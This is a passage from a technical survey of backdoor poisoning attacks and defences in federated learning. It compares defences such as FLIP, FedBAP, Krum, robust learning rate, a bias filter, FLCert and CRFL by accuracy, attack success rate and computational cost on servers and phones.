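| MNIST | 98.7% / 100% | 97.2% / 22.4% | 96.6% / 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.4% / 100% | 78.8% / 30.7% | 73.0% / 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% / 84.7% | 75.3% / 52.5% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

Much of the protection comes from refusing to answer, which takes almost no computation but lowers accuracy. With the threshold for refusing but no training on stamped images, the attack still succeeded 52% of the time on MNIST, 99% on Fashion-MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10.

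Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences fail against this continuous attack, but their MNIST results include an exception. Krum, a server-side filter, had 97.6% accuracy and a 0.1% attack success rate, both better than FLIP's. On CIFAR-10, Krum also had a lower attack success rate than FLIP, but its accuracy fell to 40%.

The extra time on a client depends mostly on the number of search steps, which is configurable. Each batch of 64 clean images comes with 64 stamped ones, so the weight update alone takes about twice the usual computation. Every search step on a full batch adds roughly one forward-backward pass. With ten steps per batch, the client would do about 12 times the usual computation, similar to standard adversarial training.

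### What is provable about FLIP

FLIP, which Zhang and colleagues call a provable defence, does not certify individual inputs. Their theorems concern the change in the model's loss and assume logistic regression with one honest client and one malicious client. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that extending the proof to multi-layer networks is not trivial. All the results in the table come from such networks.

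Let $\Delta W$ be the difference that the defence makes to the weights, so that $(x\Delta W)_t$ is the resulting change in the score of label $t$. If $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss with the defence and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss without it, then for an input $x$ with label $y$,

$$\min_t\,(x\Delta W)_t - (x\Delta W)_y \;\le\; \mathcal{L}' - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \max_t\,(x\Delta W)_t - (x\Delta W)_y$$

For a triggered input, $y$ is the attacker's label, so the defender wants the loss to rise. By the main theorem, the sum of the lower bound over the triggered inputs is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel. The permitted error depends on the real trigger, which the honest clients don't know, so they cannot check whether the condition holds.

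The result is also weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The lower bound is the smallest score change among all labels minus the change for one of those labels, so it can never be above zero. At best, the theorem proves that the defence does not reduce the loss on triggered inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate must fall, but the theorem would also hold if the loss stayed the same. They use the same bound to calculate how many additional triggered inputs the model is guaranteed to refuse, and that number is therefore zero.

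The FLIP paper argues that certified accuracy suits attacks on test inputs, and that for poisoned training it makes more sense to certify how the loss changes. But CRFL and FLCert certify individual predictions against poisoned training. FLIP's evidence is experimental. In the setting of its theorems, FLIP reduced the success rate of the continuous attack from 64% to 5%, and clean accuracy fell from 83% to 81%.

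### A more recent defence and its cost

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested FLIP with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and ResNet-18, FLIP kept the average success rate of two attacks below 9%. A third attack, A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger to the current shared model, succeeded 100% of the time.

FedBAP reduced all three to between 1.5% and 2.4%. It also reconstructs a trigger, but the clients determine its position together. In round 100 of 200, every client searches for the smallest effective mask, and the server averages the masks into one. Each client then searches for the pattern within this mask that most changes the model's internal representation of an image. In all later rounds, the selected clients make ten training passes over stamped images with correct labels before their two ordinary passes. The server increases the weight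 of the stamped images whenever their influence fades.

Yan and colleagues give no running times, but their settings allow an estimate. The table shows the average number of passes a client makes over its data during the whole of training, treating all passes as equal.

| Work | Plain averaging | FedBAP, 10 classes | FedBAP, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Search for the mask | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
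| Search for the pattern | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Training on stamped images | 0 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Total | 40 | about 1,240 | about 10,240 |

With ten classes, FedBAP takes about 31 times as much client computation as plain averaging, and with a hundred classes it takes about 256 times as much. Most of this computation goes into searching for the mask, because each client makes 100 passes for every class. The algorithm also requires all clients to run this search in the same round, which hospitals could arrange but a large network of phones could not.

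FedBAP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.0%, compared with 85.8% for plain averaging. Yan and colleagues say the stamped images help the model generalise. Longer training may explain much of the gain, since clients make six times as many passes in the later rounds. A simpler version with random patterns and a fixed weight for the stamped images still reached 88.6%, but the attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

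The strength of the defence also needs tuning. In tests with 10% to 40% malicious clients, Yan and colleagues used a larger scaling step against the two more sophisticated attacks. Against A3FL with 40% malicious clients, a step below 3 allowed the backdoor to return, while a step of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy. A server that doesn't know which attack it faces would have to guess this value.

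## What defences without proofs cost and where they fail

Most empirical defences train a single model once and make each prediction with one pass through it. FLIP and FedBAP require a lot of extra training from clients, but more commonly the clients train as usual and the server examines their updates before averaging them. This examination takes little computation. Its larger drawbacks are lost accuracy and discarded honest updates, and it can fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

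### What the server computes

*Krum* looks for the update with the closest neighbours. For each of the $N$ updates $u_i$ in a round, the server adds up the distances to the nearest $N-m-2$ other updates, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients it allows for:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|u_i - u_j\|$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of those nearest updates. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, while *Multi-Krum* averages several updates with low scores. Both compare every pair of updates over all $d$ weights, so the computation grows in proportion to $N^2d$.

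*Robust learning rate* (RLR) treats each client's update as a vote to raise or lower each weight. If the margin between the two sides is at least a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the average update as usual. Otherwise, it moves the weight in the opposite direction. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a vote of seven to three passes, but a vote of six to four leads to a reversal. This takes on the order of $Nd$ operations.

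Wilkerson and colleagues examine far fewer numbers. The last layer of a classifier has one *bias* per label, which the model adds to that label's score. Their filter computes four statistics for each client from the changes to these $b$ biases alone: the smallest and largest change, the standard deviation and the skewness. Before averaging, the filter drops clients whose statistics stand out. The work is proportional to $Nb$, plus a little sorting.

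The following table applies these formulas to the CIFAR-10 classifier that Wilkerson and colleagues used, which has 537,610 weights and biases, including ten biases in the last layer. One operation means comparing or counting one number.

| Clients in the round | Multi-Krum | Robust learning rate | Bias filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 million | 5.4 million | 100 |
| 40 | 419 million | 21.5 million | 400 |
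| 5,000 | 6.7 trillion | 2.7 billion | 50,000 |

In the ten-client experiment, each client has 5,000 images and processes each one twice per round. Every weight is used in at least one multiplication per image, so one client's forward passes alone take more than five billion multiplications per round, over 200 times as many as the server needs for Multi-Krum. The differences in the table therefore matter only when a round has very many clients. Even then, the bias filter saves less computation than the difference in the table, because the server still has to average the updates that pass.

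Multi-Krum and the bias filter require the server to inspect information from each client separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. RLR might work with secure aggregation, since it needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs.

### Why ten biases can reveal an attacker

Wilkerson and colleagues found by experiment that malicious clients' bias updates stand out, and they confirmed this in 50 runs. The usual training loss for classifiers explains the pattern. Its gradient with respect to the bias of label $c$ is

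$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = \bar p_c - q_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to label $c$, averaged over the client's examples, and $q_c$ is the share of those examples that carry the label. Training moves the bias against the gradient, so the bias rises when a label is more common in the client's data than in the model's predictions.

Suppose every client's pictures are 10% dogs and 10% horses, and an attacker puts a trigger on half of its dogs and relabels them as horses. Its data is now labelled 5% dogs and 15% horses. Training on this data raises the attacker's bias for horses and lowers its bias for dogs, while the honest clients' biases hardly change.

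The same formula shows why the filter works less well on non-IID data. An honest client with many images of horses and few of dogs produces an update similar to a malicious client's. Wilkerson and colleagues found honest and malicious clients harder to separate when each client held one person's handwriting.

They also argue that reading so few numbers protects privacy. The server does learn less than it would from a whole update, but it can still estimate from these ten numbers how common each label is in a client's data. A hospital may not want to disclose this if the labels are diagnoses.

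### Tests with a few attackers

The next table shows Wilkerson and colleagues' results when all clients have similar data. Each entry gives the accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate. The first three columns use ten clients, one of them malicious. The last column uses CIFAR-10 with the AlexNet-style model and 40 clients. Four of these are malicious, and each of the four trains on a different part of the trigger. The *hybrid* applies RLR to the updates that pass the bias filter. *Lockdown* has each client train only part of the network and removes weights that too few clients consider important.

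| Defence | CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | Fashion-MNIST | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 79.5% / 91.0% | 85.1% / 43.2% | 93.4% / 100% | 78.7% / 66.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5% / 99.8% | 76.1% / 47.7% | 93.3% / 99.5% | 77.0% / 4.9% |
| Robust learning rate | 54.1% / 3.6% | 57.5% / 8.0% | 92.5% / 0% | 71.8% / 8.5% |
| Lockdown | 53.7% / 69.5% | 85.1% / 6.3% | 89.9% / 69.0% | 13.6% / 84.2% |
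| Bias filter | 73.7% / 8.3% | 77.9% / 12.4% | 92.2% / 0.7% | 72.8% / 4.5% |
| Hybrid | 74.2% / 7.3% | 78.2% / 8.3% | 91.9% / 1.8% | 72.6% / 3.8% |

RLR stops the attack on CIFAR-10, but it lowers the AlexNet-style model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. The hybrid stops the attack nearly as well and lowers accuracy by about five points. Wilkerson and colleagues write that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against plain averaging and more than 99% of the time against Multi-Krum in each of these first three settings, but their figures for ResNet-9 are 43.2% and 47.7%, respectively.

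The hybrid is the most consistent of the defences, but others sometimes do better. On ResNet-9, Lockdown has higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate than the hybrid. Against the split trigger, Multi-Krum's accuracy is more than four points higher than the hybrid's, with an attack success rate only about one point higher.

For non-IID data, Wilkerson and colleagues used the handwritten digits of Federated EMNIST, spread over 3,383 clients, with 33 clients per round. The attackers trained the model to classify a 1 with a plus sign in the corner as a 7.

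| Defence | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Robust learning rate | 0.16% | 99.89% |
| Bias filter | 0.84% | 98.7% |
| Hybrid | 1.6% | 1.5% |

RLR collapses because of its threshold, which was 7 in this experiment. Suppose the honest clients are evenly divided over a weight that matters to the backdoor. With 10% of clients malicious, about three attackers take part in each round. Their majority of three is below the threshold, so the server moves the weight against them. With 30% malicious, there are about ten attackers, which is enough to exceed the threshold, so the server moves the weight in their direction. The hybrid probably still works because its filter removes enough attackers to bring their majority back below the threshold.

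The attackers in these experiments poisoned their data and then trained normally, and none tried to evade the filter. A malicious client can send any update it likes, and a server that reads only ten of the update's 537,610 numbers cannot detect tampering confined to the rest. Wilkerson and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantees.

### Honest updates in the bin

Their filter also discards many honest updates. As they describe it, an update passes only if its largest bias change is below the median for that round, so at least half of the clients fail in every round, even if nobody is attacking. The smallest change must also exceed the 75th percentile, which only about a quarter of the clients can do.

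Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may exclude some honest updates and point out that accuracy remains high. But a phone whose update is excluded has wasted its battery and bandwidth. To average as many updates as before, the server would need at least twice as many clients per round. Timing only the server's calculations leaves out this overhead for clients, which may well be the largest.

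### Seconds and percentages

Wilkerson and colleagues measured the average length of a round, using one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor for the whole simulated federation. Plain averaging was fastest and Lockdown slowest. RLR and the two versions of the bias filter added little time. The comparison leaves out CRFL, FLCert and adversarial training, so it does not show how much time the filter saves over them.

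Two other recent defences show how hard such measurements are to compare. With ten clients, FeRA takes about 6.4 seconds per round, or 23% of a round of about 28 seconds. RepGuard takes 8 to 10 seconds on top of about 230 seconds of client training, which adds about 4%. FeRA takes less time but has the higher percentage, partly because its rounds are short. With RepGuard's client training time, the same 6.4 seconds would be a share below 3%.

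Neither figure would apply to a real federation. The server's time depends on its hardware, the size of the model and the number of clients, and methods that compare pairs of clients slow down more than the others as that number grows. Phones also train more slowly than a graphics processor, so the server's share of the total time would be smaller even though the defence needs just as much computation.

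Defences can be ranked fairly only if they are tested on the same machine, with the same model and clients. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a test framework for this purpose. The table shows some of its results on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits from 3,550 writers. Each writer is a client, and 30 clients take part in each round. The accuracy figures come from training without an attack. The last two columns give attack success rates when 10% of the clients are malicious, for a fixed white patch and for IBA, an attack that trains a separate network to design its triggers.

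| Defence | Server time per round | Accuracy | Fixed patch | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.35 s | 74.8% | 65.2% | 97.6% |
| Norm clipping | 0.40 s | 73.3% | 66.9% | 98.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.36 s | 70.8% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| RFA | 0.39 s | 68.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 0.44 s | 68.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Median | 0.33 s | 54.1% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.37 s | 27.9% | 0.2% | 73.9% |
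| FoolsGold | 0.58 s | 10.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

Norm clipping scales down updates whose norm exceeds a limit. The trimmed mean drops the extreme values for each model parameter before averaging, and the median keeps only the middle value. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another.

No defence in the table adds more than a quarter of a second, and Krum's pairwise comparisons take less than a tenth of a second longer than averaging. The defences differ much more in accuracy. RLR stops the fixed-patch attack almost completely, but a model trained with it from the start classifies only 27.9% of clean images correctly.

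RLR's accuracy depends on the set-up as well as the method. Dao and colleagues fixed the server's learning rate at 0.1 for every defence that uses one. Wilkerson and colleagues used 1.0 and reported 87.3% accuracy for RLR on Federated EMNIST, but their task was also easier, with ten digits to tell apart instead of 62 characters.

### Which defences stop which attacks

Three of the defences in the table made the fixed patch considerably more successful than under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where the patch's success rate rose from 58.2% to 81.0% with RFA and 86.5% with FoolsGold. With non-IID data, honest clients can look more unusual than attackers who resemble one another or poison only part of their data. A rule that gives less weight to unusual updates may then reduce the influence of honest clients.

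Krum and the trimmed mean fail in opposite situations. With Krum on CIFAR-10, the fixed-patch attack succeeded 5.1% of the time when randomly selected attackers took part over 300 rounds, but 75.8% of the time when all the attackers acted together in one round and scaled up their updates. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates lie close to one another, so Krum treats them as typical. With the trimmed mean, the 300-round attack succeeded 82.6% of the time and the single-round attack 0.8%. These results therefore do not show which of the two to use when the type of attack is unknown.

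The IBA attack got past almost every defence. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates, but the attack still succeeded every time. Dao and colleagues gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

A likely reason is that IBA depends only partly on poisoning. Its triggers exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has, and on CIFAR-10 they fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attackers sent any poisoned updates. Those weaknesses would remain even if the defence removed every malicious client or used a certificate that covers only the training data, such as FLCert's. A joint certificate for the training data and the test input could help if the trigger is small enough.

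Filters also rejected many honest updates. In FEMNIST rounds with no malicious clients, *DeepSight*, which inspects and clusters the updates, rejected 25.6% of them. *FLAME*, which clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, rejected 39.3%. *BackdoorIndicator*, which adds a test task to the model and checks how each client's version performs on it, rejected 99.1%, and accuracy fell to 61.3%.

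Dao and colleagues also found errors in the published code of several attacks. The code for A3FL, the attack that defeated FLIP in Yan and colleagues' tests, allowed triggered images to contain pixel values that no real image can have. Correcting this made A3FL much less effective, though it still succeeded 97% of the time against plain averaging on CIFAR-10. Some of the published success rates that make defences look weak may therefore be too high.

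In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues built a framework with 14 attacks and 17 defences. According to the paper's ICLR 2026 abstract, some defences reduce accuracy severely or slow aggregation enough to limit their use. Most attacks take so long to train that a server could exclude the attackers by setting a deadline for updates. Cross-device systems usually have a deadline anyway, so this protection adds no overhead, but it doesn't work against an attacker who trains on a fast computer instead of a phone.

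### An attacker who knows the defence

All these tests use attacks that researchers designed in advance. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead adapted the attack to each defence. Their attacker knows which defence the server uses and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. They tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and counted a defence as broken if the backdoor succeeded more than half the time.

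One malicious client was enough to break Krum, norm clipping and a method that fine-tunes the finished model on clean data. Two were enough to break FLAME and both versions of *median of means*, which averages random groups of updates and then takes the median of the averages. Multi-Metrics, a filter that combines three distance measures, failed at four. Once eight of the 20 clients were malicious, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time against all seven defences.

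The contrast with ordinary tests is sharpest for Krum. In Dao and colleagues' long attack with a fixed patch, Krum limited the success rate to 5.1% when 10% of the clients were malicious. Fenaux and colleagues reached 97.3% against it with a single malicious client, 5% of the total. Norm clipping has the advantage that it can work with secure aggregation, because clients can prove cryptographically that their updates are within the norm limit, but a single adaptive client still reached a 90.5% success rate against it.

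The mathematical guarantees of Krum and median of means did not prevent this. They concern the combined update, for example how far malicious clients can move it from the average of the honest clients' updates. The small errors they allow in each weight can add up over millions of weights and change a label, so a proof about the combined update does not certify the prediction.

These results are the best argument for such certificates. Suppose the same 20 clients are split into five fixed groups of four, as in FLCert-D, and each group trains its own model. If all five models agree on a label, two malicious clients cannot change it, however much they know about the defence or the honest updates. If only four agree, one malicious client still cannot change it. The server must store and run five models, and each is trained on 10,000 images instead of 50,000, which will probably lower accuracy.

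The guarantee no longer applies if three malicious clients are in three different groups, because the three models they influence can outvote the other two. CRFL's certificate would not cover Fenaux and colleagues' attacker, because it assumes bounded changes to the data and a limit on how far clients scale their updates.

Their attacker is also stronger than most real ones would be. A client does not normally see the other clients' updates, especially before sending its own, so an ordinary attacker might need more than one or two accomplices. How many more is unknown, whereas the certificate for the five groups does not depend on what the attacker can find out.

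### Combining a filter with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues propose an uncertified defence that needs less computation than certified ones and combines two methods with opposite weaknesses. A filter or robust aggregation rule stops malicious updates that differ greatly from the honest ones. An attacker can avoid it by staying close to the honest updates, but this plants a weaker backdoor, which fine-tuning on clean data may erase. The table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 it took to break each defence alone and with fine-tuning added. The last two columns describe the combined defence. Where it was never broken, they give results for eight malicious clients.

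| Defence | Alone | With fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Three of the six combinations kept the backdoor's success rate below 50% against eight malicious clients, and they also did so on non-IID data and on MNIST. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of inputs with the trigger still got the attacker's label. Accuracy was 5 to 10 points below the 84.6% that an undefended model reached under attack, a loss Fenaux and colleagues call minimal.

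They reason that, with a suitable pair of methods, fine-tuning erases every backdoor that the filter misses. They conjecture that such a pair exists and support this with experiments, but they have not proved it. The experiments are convincing only to the extent that their attacks are the strongest possible, which is also unproven. A new attack could still defeat the combination, as it could any other empirical defence.

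The additional computation is small, and the server does all of it. After federated training, the server fine-tunes the model for 100 passes over 2,000 clean images, 4% of the size of the training set. This equals four passes over all the training data. Prediction still takes one pass through one model. Fenaux and colleagues give no running times.

The clean images may be harder to get than the computing power. Dao and colleagues exclude such data from their tests because they consider it incompatible with the privacy federated learning promises, and Wilkerson and colleagues call a similar requirement in another defence unrealistic. A group of hospitals might be able to assemble 2,000 scans that all of them trust, but the operator of a phone keyboard would need people willing to hand over what they type.

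## Choosing a defence when devices are weak

The defences are easiest to compare if they all get the same training budget. Suppose 1,000 phones train a model over 1,000 rounds, and the server selects 10% of the phones in each round. Each phone then trains 100 times on average, and the server receives 100,000 updates. Cao and colleagues used this budget to compare the load FLCert puts on clients with that of a single model. In the table, one ordinary training session on one phone counts as 1.

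| Method | Computation per phone | Models to store | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| CRFL, 1,000 noisy copies | 100 | 1, plus random seeds | 1,000 |
| FLCert-D, 500 groups | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Adversarial training, 10 search steps | 1,100 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias filter | 100 | 1 | 1 |

FLCert-D's 500 groups have two phones each on average, and every phone trains in each of 100 rounds. The total is 500 × 2 × 100 = 100,000 updates, the same as for one model. A hundred rounds are enough because a small group has less data to fit. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues' single model took about 1,000 rounds to converge, and a group's model took fewer than 100.

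If an ordinary session takes one minute, a phone trains for 100 minutes in total. Adversarial training raises that to more than 18 hours. If the phone has only 100 minutes to spare, adversarial training has to stop after about 91 rounds, but Shah and colleagues needed about 800 on non-IID data.

The bias filter and CRFL are both worse choices than their rows suggest. The bias filter discards at least half of the updates, so on average at least 50 of a phone's 100 sessions are wasted. CRFL's theorem assumes that every client takes part in every round. Even if it were extended to rounds with 100 of the 1,000 phones, an attacker's share of the average would be 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the certified radius would shrink to a tenth of its size.

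### Where the predictions happen

A network the size of ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and takes up 44 MB at 32 bits per weight. FLCert-D's 500 models of this size need 22 GB. CRFL needs only 44 MB if it regenerates its noisy copies from random seeds.

A server can handle either. Cao and colleagues describe the computation needed for prediction as manageable, partly because the models can vote in parallel. Their machine had ten graphics processors, so each would hold 2.2 GB of models and run 50 passes per input, but a phone can't divide the work this way.

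We can roughly estimate the burden on a phone by assuming that one pass takes 20 milliseconds at 2 watts and that the battery holds 15 watt-hours. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Passes per prediction | Time | Energy | Predictions per full battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.04 J | 1,350,000 |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 0.8 J | 67,500 |
| 500 | 10 s | 20 J | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 20 s | 40 J | 1,350 |

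A ten-second delay is too long for a keyboard that suggests a word after every word typed, but may be acceptable in an app that identifies a plant from a photo.

The table also leaves out memory. Few phones can keep 22 GB of models in working memory, so most would have to read them from storage for every vote, which takes another 22 seconds at 1 GB per second. CRFL avoids this but has to draw 11 billion random numbers per prediction. In a fully connected network, each weight is used in only one multiplication per pass, so drawing the noise could take longer than the passes.

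Voting uses more computation than training after relatively few predictions. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a client processed five batches of 32 images per round, or 16,000 images over 100 rounds. A training step takes about three times as long as a forward pass, so this training equals about 48,000 forward passes. A phone that votes with 500 models does that many passes in 96 predictions. Adversarial training would add ten times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 480,000 passes, which the voting phone reaches after 960 predictions. Adversarial training therefore takes less computation on a phone that makes predictions all day, but it doesn't provide the certificate that voting does.

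Moving the vote to a server avoids the phone's battery and memory limits, but the phone then has to send its inputs to the server. A keyboard app would have to send what the user types, and keeping that text on the phone was one reason for using federated learning.

### Cheaper votes and what remains of the proof

CRFL can use fewer votes by starting with 100 noisy copies and drawing the other 900 only if the result is too close. Either attempt could produce a false certificate by chance, so each should get half of the error tolerance. With a total tolerance of 0.001, this raises the margin for 100 copies only slightly, from 0.186 to 0.195. In the earlier MNIST example, a vote of 95% to 3% among 100 copies still gives a radius of 0.94, compared with 1.67 for all 1,000. If 80% of inputs stop at the first attempt, the average falls to 280 passes per prediction. Stopping early always reduces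 the certified radius, so the server should fix the radius it requires in advance.

FLCert-D can stop early and keep its certificate exact, with no statistical allowance. The server queries the models one at a time and stops once the remaining votes cannot change the result. To certify a prediction against 100 malicious clients, a final lead of 201 votes is enough. If the first 351 models agree, the lead will be at least 202 even if the other 149 all vote for one rival, so the server can stop there and make 30% fewer passes. No majority is certain until about half of the models have voted, so this method cannot save much more than half of the passes.

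Random sampling saves more passes. Suppose the server queries 100 of the 500 models, chosen at random for each input, and all 100 agree. With an error tolerance of 0.001, at least 93% of all 500 models would then vote for the same label, and the prediction would withstand about 216 malicious clients. A unanimous vote of all 500 would withstand 249 or 250. Sampling doesn't reduce storage, because any of the 500 models may be needed for the next input. A phone that permanently stored the same 100 models would have a smaller ensemble, and its unanimous vote would withstand only 49 or 50.

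Using fewer groups reduces both storage and the number of forward passes. With 20 groups, the 11-million-weight models take up 880 MB in total, but the vote withstands at most 10 malicious phones out of 1,000.

Larger groups can also use aggregation rules such as Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, which are not defined for two clients. When Cao and colleagues tried these with 200 groups, the trimmed mean and the median gave about the same certified accuracy as plain averaging, and Krum gave less. Under the attacks they tested, when few clients were malicious, a single model was generally at least as accurate as the ensemble, and the backdoor succeeded less often against the single model. An operator who expects only a few attackers and doesn't need a guarantee may therefore gain nothing from the ensemble.

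Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 reduces 500 models from 22 GB to 5.5 GB, though the phone still has to run 500 passes. FLCert-D's proof still holds if the server compresses each group's model by a fixed procedure that uses nothing from other groups. Compression is then the last step of that group's training, so a malicious client in another group cannot affect it. The certificate has to be computed from the compressed models' votes, since compression may change some of them.

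In CRFL, the server can round the weights after adding noise, because CRFL's proof allows any processing of a noisy copy. Rounding before adding noise is not safe, because two almost equal weights can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, which moves the clean and poisoned models further apart than the proof assumes.

**Selected inputs.** A phone could use a single model for most inputs and a vote among many models for the few that matter most. If 5% of inputs go to a vote among 500 models, a prediction takes about 26 forward passes on average. The other 95% of inputs have no certificate. CRFL can use its final model without noise for these inputs. FLCert-D has no model trained on everyone's data, so the phones would have to train one as well, which doubles their training work.

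The rule that selects which inputs go to a vote must not depend on the model that may be poisoned. A backdoored model usually gives its answer with high confidence when the input contains the trigger, so a rule that calls a vote only when the single model's confidence is low would usually miss the attack. A safer rule depends on the application, for example by requiring a vote for every payment and none for photo albums.

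A server can also use distillation, which trains one new model, the *student*, to give the same answers as an ensemble. The student needs only one pass per prediction, so distillation is the most attractive way to save computation on a phone. However, the certificate covers the ensemble's vote, not the student's predictions, which may differ from that vote on any input.

*Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues) describes a distillation defence without a proof of robustness. The server compares the direction of each client's model with that of the shared model, clusters the scores and keeps the models near the median of the cluster it classifies as honest. It then distils these into the new shared model using additional data, such as public unlabelled images. The paper reports accuracy above 80% and attack success rates below 17% on CIFAR-10,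 EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Alharbi and colleagues warn that distilling an ensemble without filtering it can pass a backdoor on to the student model.

The student's predictions could be certified in one special case. Suppose the server uses FLCert-D's votes to label a fixed set of public images, and every label is certified against $m$ malicious clients. An ensemble trained by honest clients would then have given the same labels. If the server trains the student on these labels alone, with fixed random choices, it gets the same student with or without the attack, so all of the student's predictions withstand $m$ malicious clients. The argument fails if even one image is uncertified. The server cannot simply leave such images out, because the attackers can influence which images lose their certificates.

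### Secure aggregation and slow phones

Secure aggregation rules out most filters, because they need access to each client's update. Dao and colleagues therefore assume a trustworthy server that receives all updates unencrypted.

FLCert-D can use secure aggregation within each group, but this protects very little in a group of two. Both phones receive the group's new model after each round, so each can subtract its own update from the change in the model and recover the other's. Hashing also leaves about 135 of the 500 groups with only one phone, whose update is fully visible to the server.

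Dividing the phones into more groups allows a stronger certificate but weakens privacy, because each sum then includes fewer phones. If an operator requires at least 50 phones in every sum, 1,000 phones can form at most 20 groups, and the vote can withstand at most 10 malicious phones.

When updates are encrypted, a defence can look for the backdoor when the model makes a prediction. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, where the server adds up updates without decrypting them. Their defence uses a small clean dataset to find *dormant* neurons, which barely respond to ordinary inputs, and sets a threshold for each class. If an input activates these neurons unusually strongly, the system rejects the prediction. They report detecting all poisoned images in a test where the backdoor otherwise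 succeeded 99% of the time.

Such a check would suit a weak device because it adds no work to training and needs no vote. But it offers no certificate, and an attacker who knows about it might train a backdoor that relies on neurons that are active anyway. A high detection rate is useful only if the system rejects few clean inputs.

Slow and unreliable phones disrupt defences that train models on small groups more than those that train a single model on many phones. When a single model averages 100 phones per round, losing five hardly matters. In a group of two, losing one leaves the other to train alone. If each phone has a 5% chance of dropping out in any given round, a pair will be missing at least one phone in about 10 of 100 rounds. The chance that both phones complete all 100 rounds is about 1 in 28,000.

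Dropouts do not invalidate FLCert-D's certificate as long as malicious clients cannot cause them. The proof requires honest groups to train the same way whether or not other groups are attacked. If the server sets a single deadline based on how fast all phones respond, malicious phones could shift it and so change which honest phones meet it. Each group should therefore have a deadline that does not depend on other groups.

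### Guarding a few nodes in a network

Some federations have no central server, and each device, or *node*, averages its model with those of its neighbours. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, propose that only a few nodes in such a network check for backdoors. In their simulations, 4 of 20 nodes did this.

These defence nodes test their neighbours' models with secret random inputs. They look for models that are overconfident on meaningless inputs, change their answers unusually when noise disturbs their internal representation, or have a few neurons that react far more strongly than the rest. The tests need only forward passes, but testing every neighbour in every round would still be too much for many devices, so a defence node checks a limited number per round. It favours neighbours it has come to trust but occasionally returns to those it has not tested for a while.

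The other nodes run no tests and give most of the weight in their averages to neighbouring defence nodes, so each needs at least one such neighbour. Pan and Tang place defence nodes at hubs and bottlenecks in networks with a few highly connected hubs. For networks where all nodes have the same number of connections, Pan and Tang choose positions that cover as many neighbours as possible.

Pan and Tang describe the results as highly competitive with existing defences. Their set-up ensured that fewer than half of each defence node's neighbours were malicious, which nobody can guarantee in a real network. Their theorem is about how training converges and does not certify individual predictions. The defence nodes are also valuable targets, because a compromised one would pass its model on to nodes that do no checking of their own.

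The division of labour is still useful for weak devices. A gateway with mains power could test models for a few dozen battery-powered sensors, whose only extra work would be weighting their averages differently.

### Repairing the model after detection

An operator can also keep computation low during training and repair the model after identifying the attackers. The simplest repair is to retrain from scratch without them, but under the common budget this takes nearly another 100,000 updates.

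Crab, a method by Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, reduces this work by returning to an earlier version of the model. The server keeps a partial history of the training. It divides the rounds into windows, in each of which the loss falls by a fixed proportion $\alpha$. If the loss falls by a proportion $\gamma$ over the whole of training, the number of windows is

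$$B = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log(1-\alpha)} \right\rfloor$$

A total fall of 90%, at 20% per window, gives 10 windows. In each window, the server selects the rounds in which the model's predictions changed most and stores the updates of the most influential clients from those rounds. Once the attackers have been identified, the server goes back to the latest stored model that they had not influenced beyond a set threshold, and the honest clients continue training from there.

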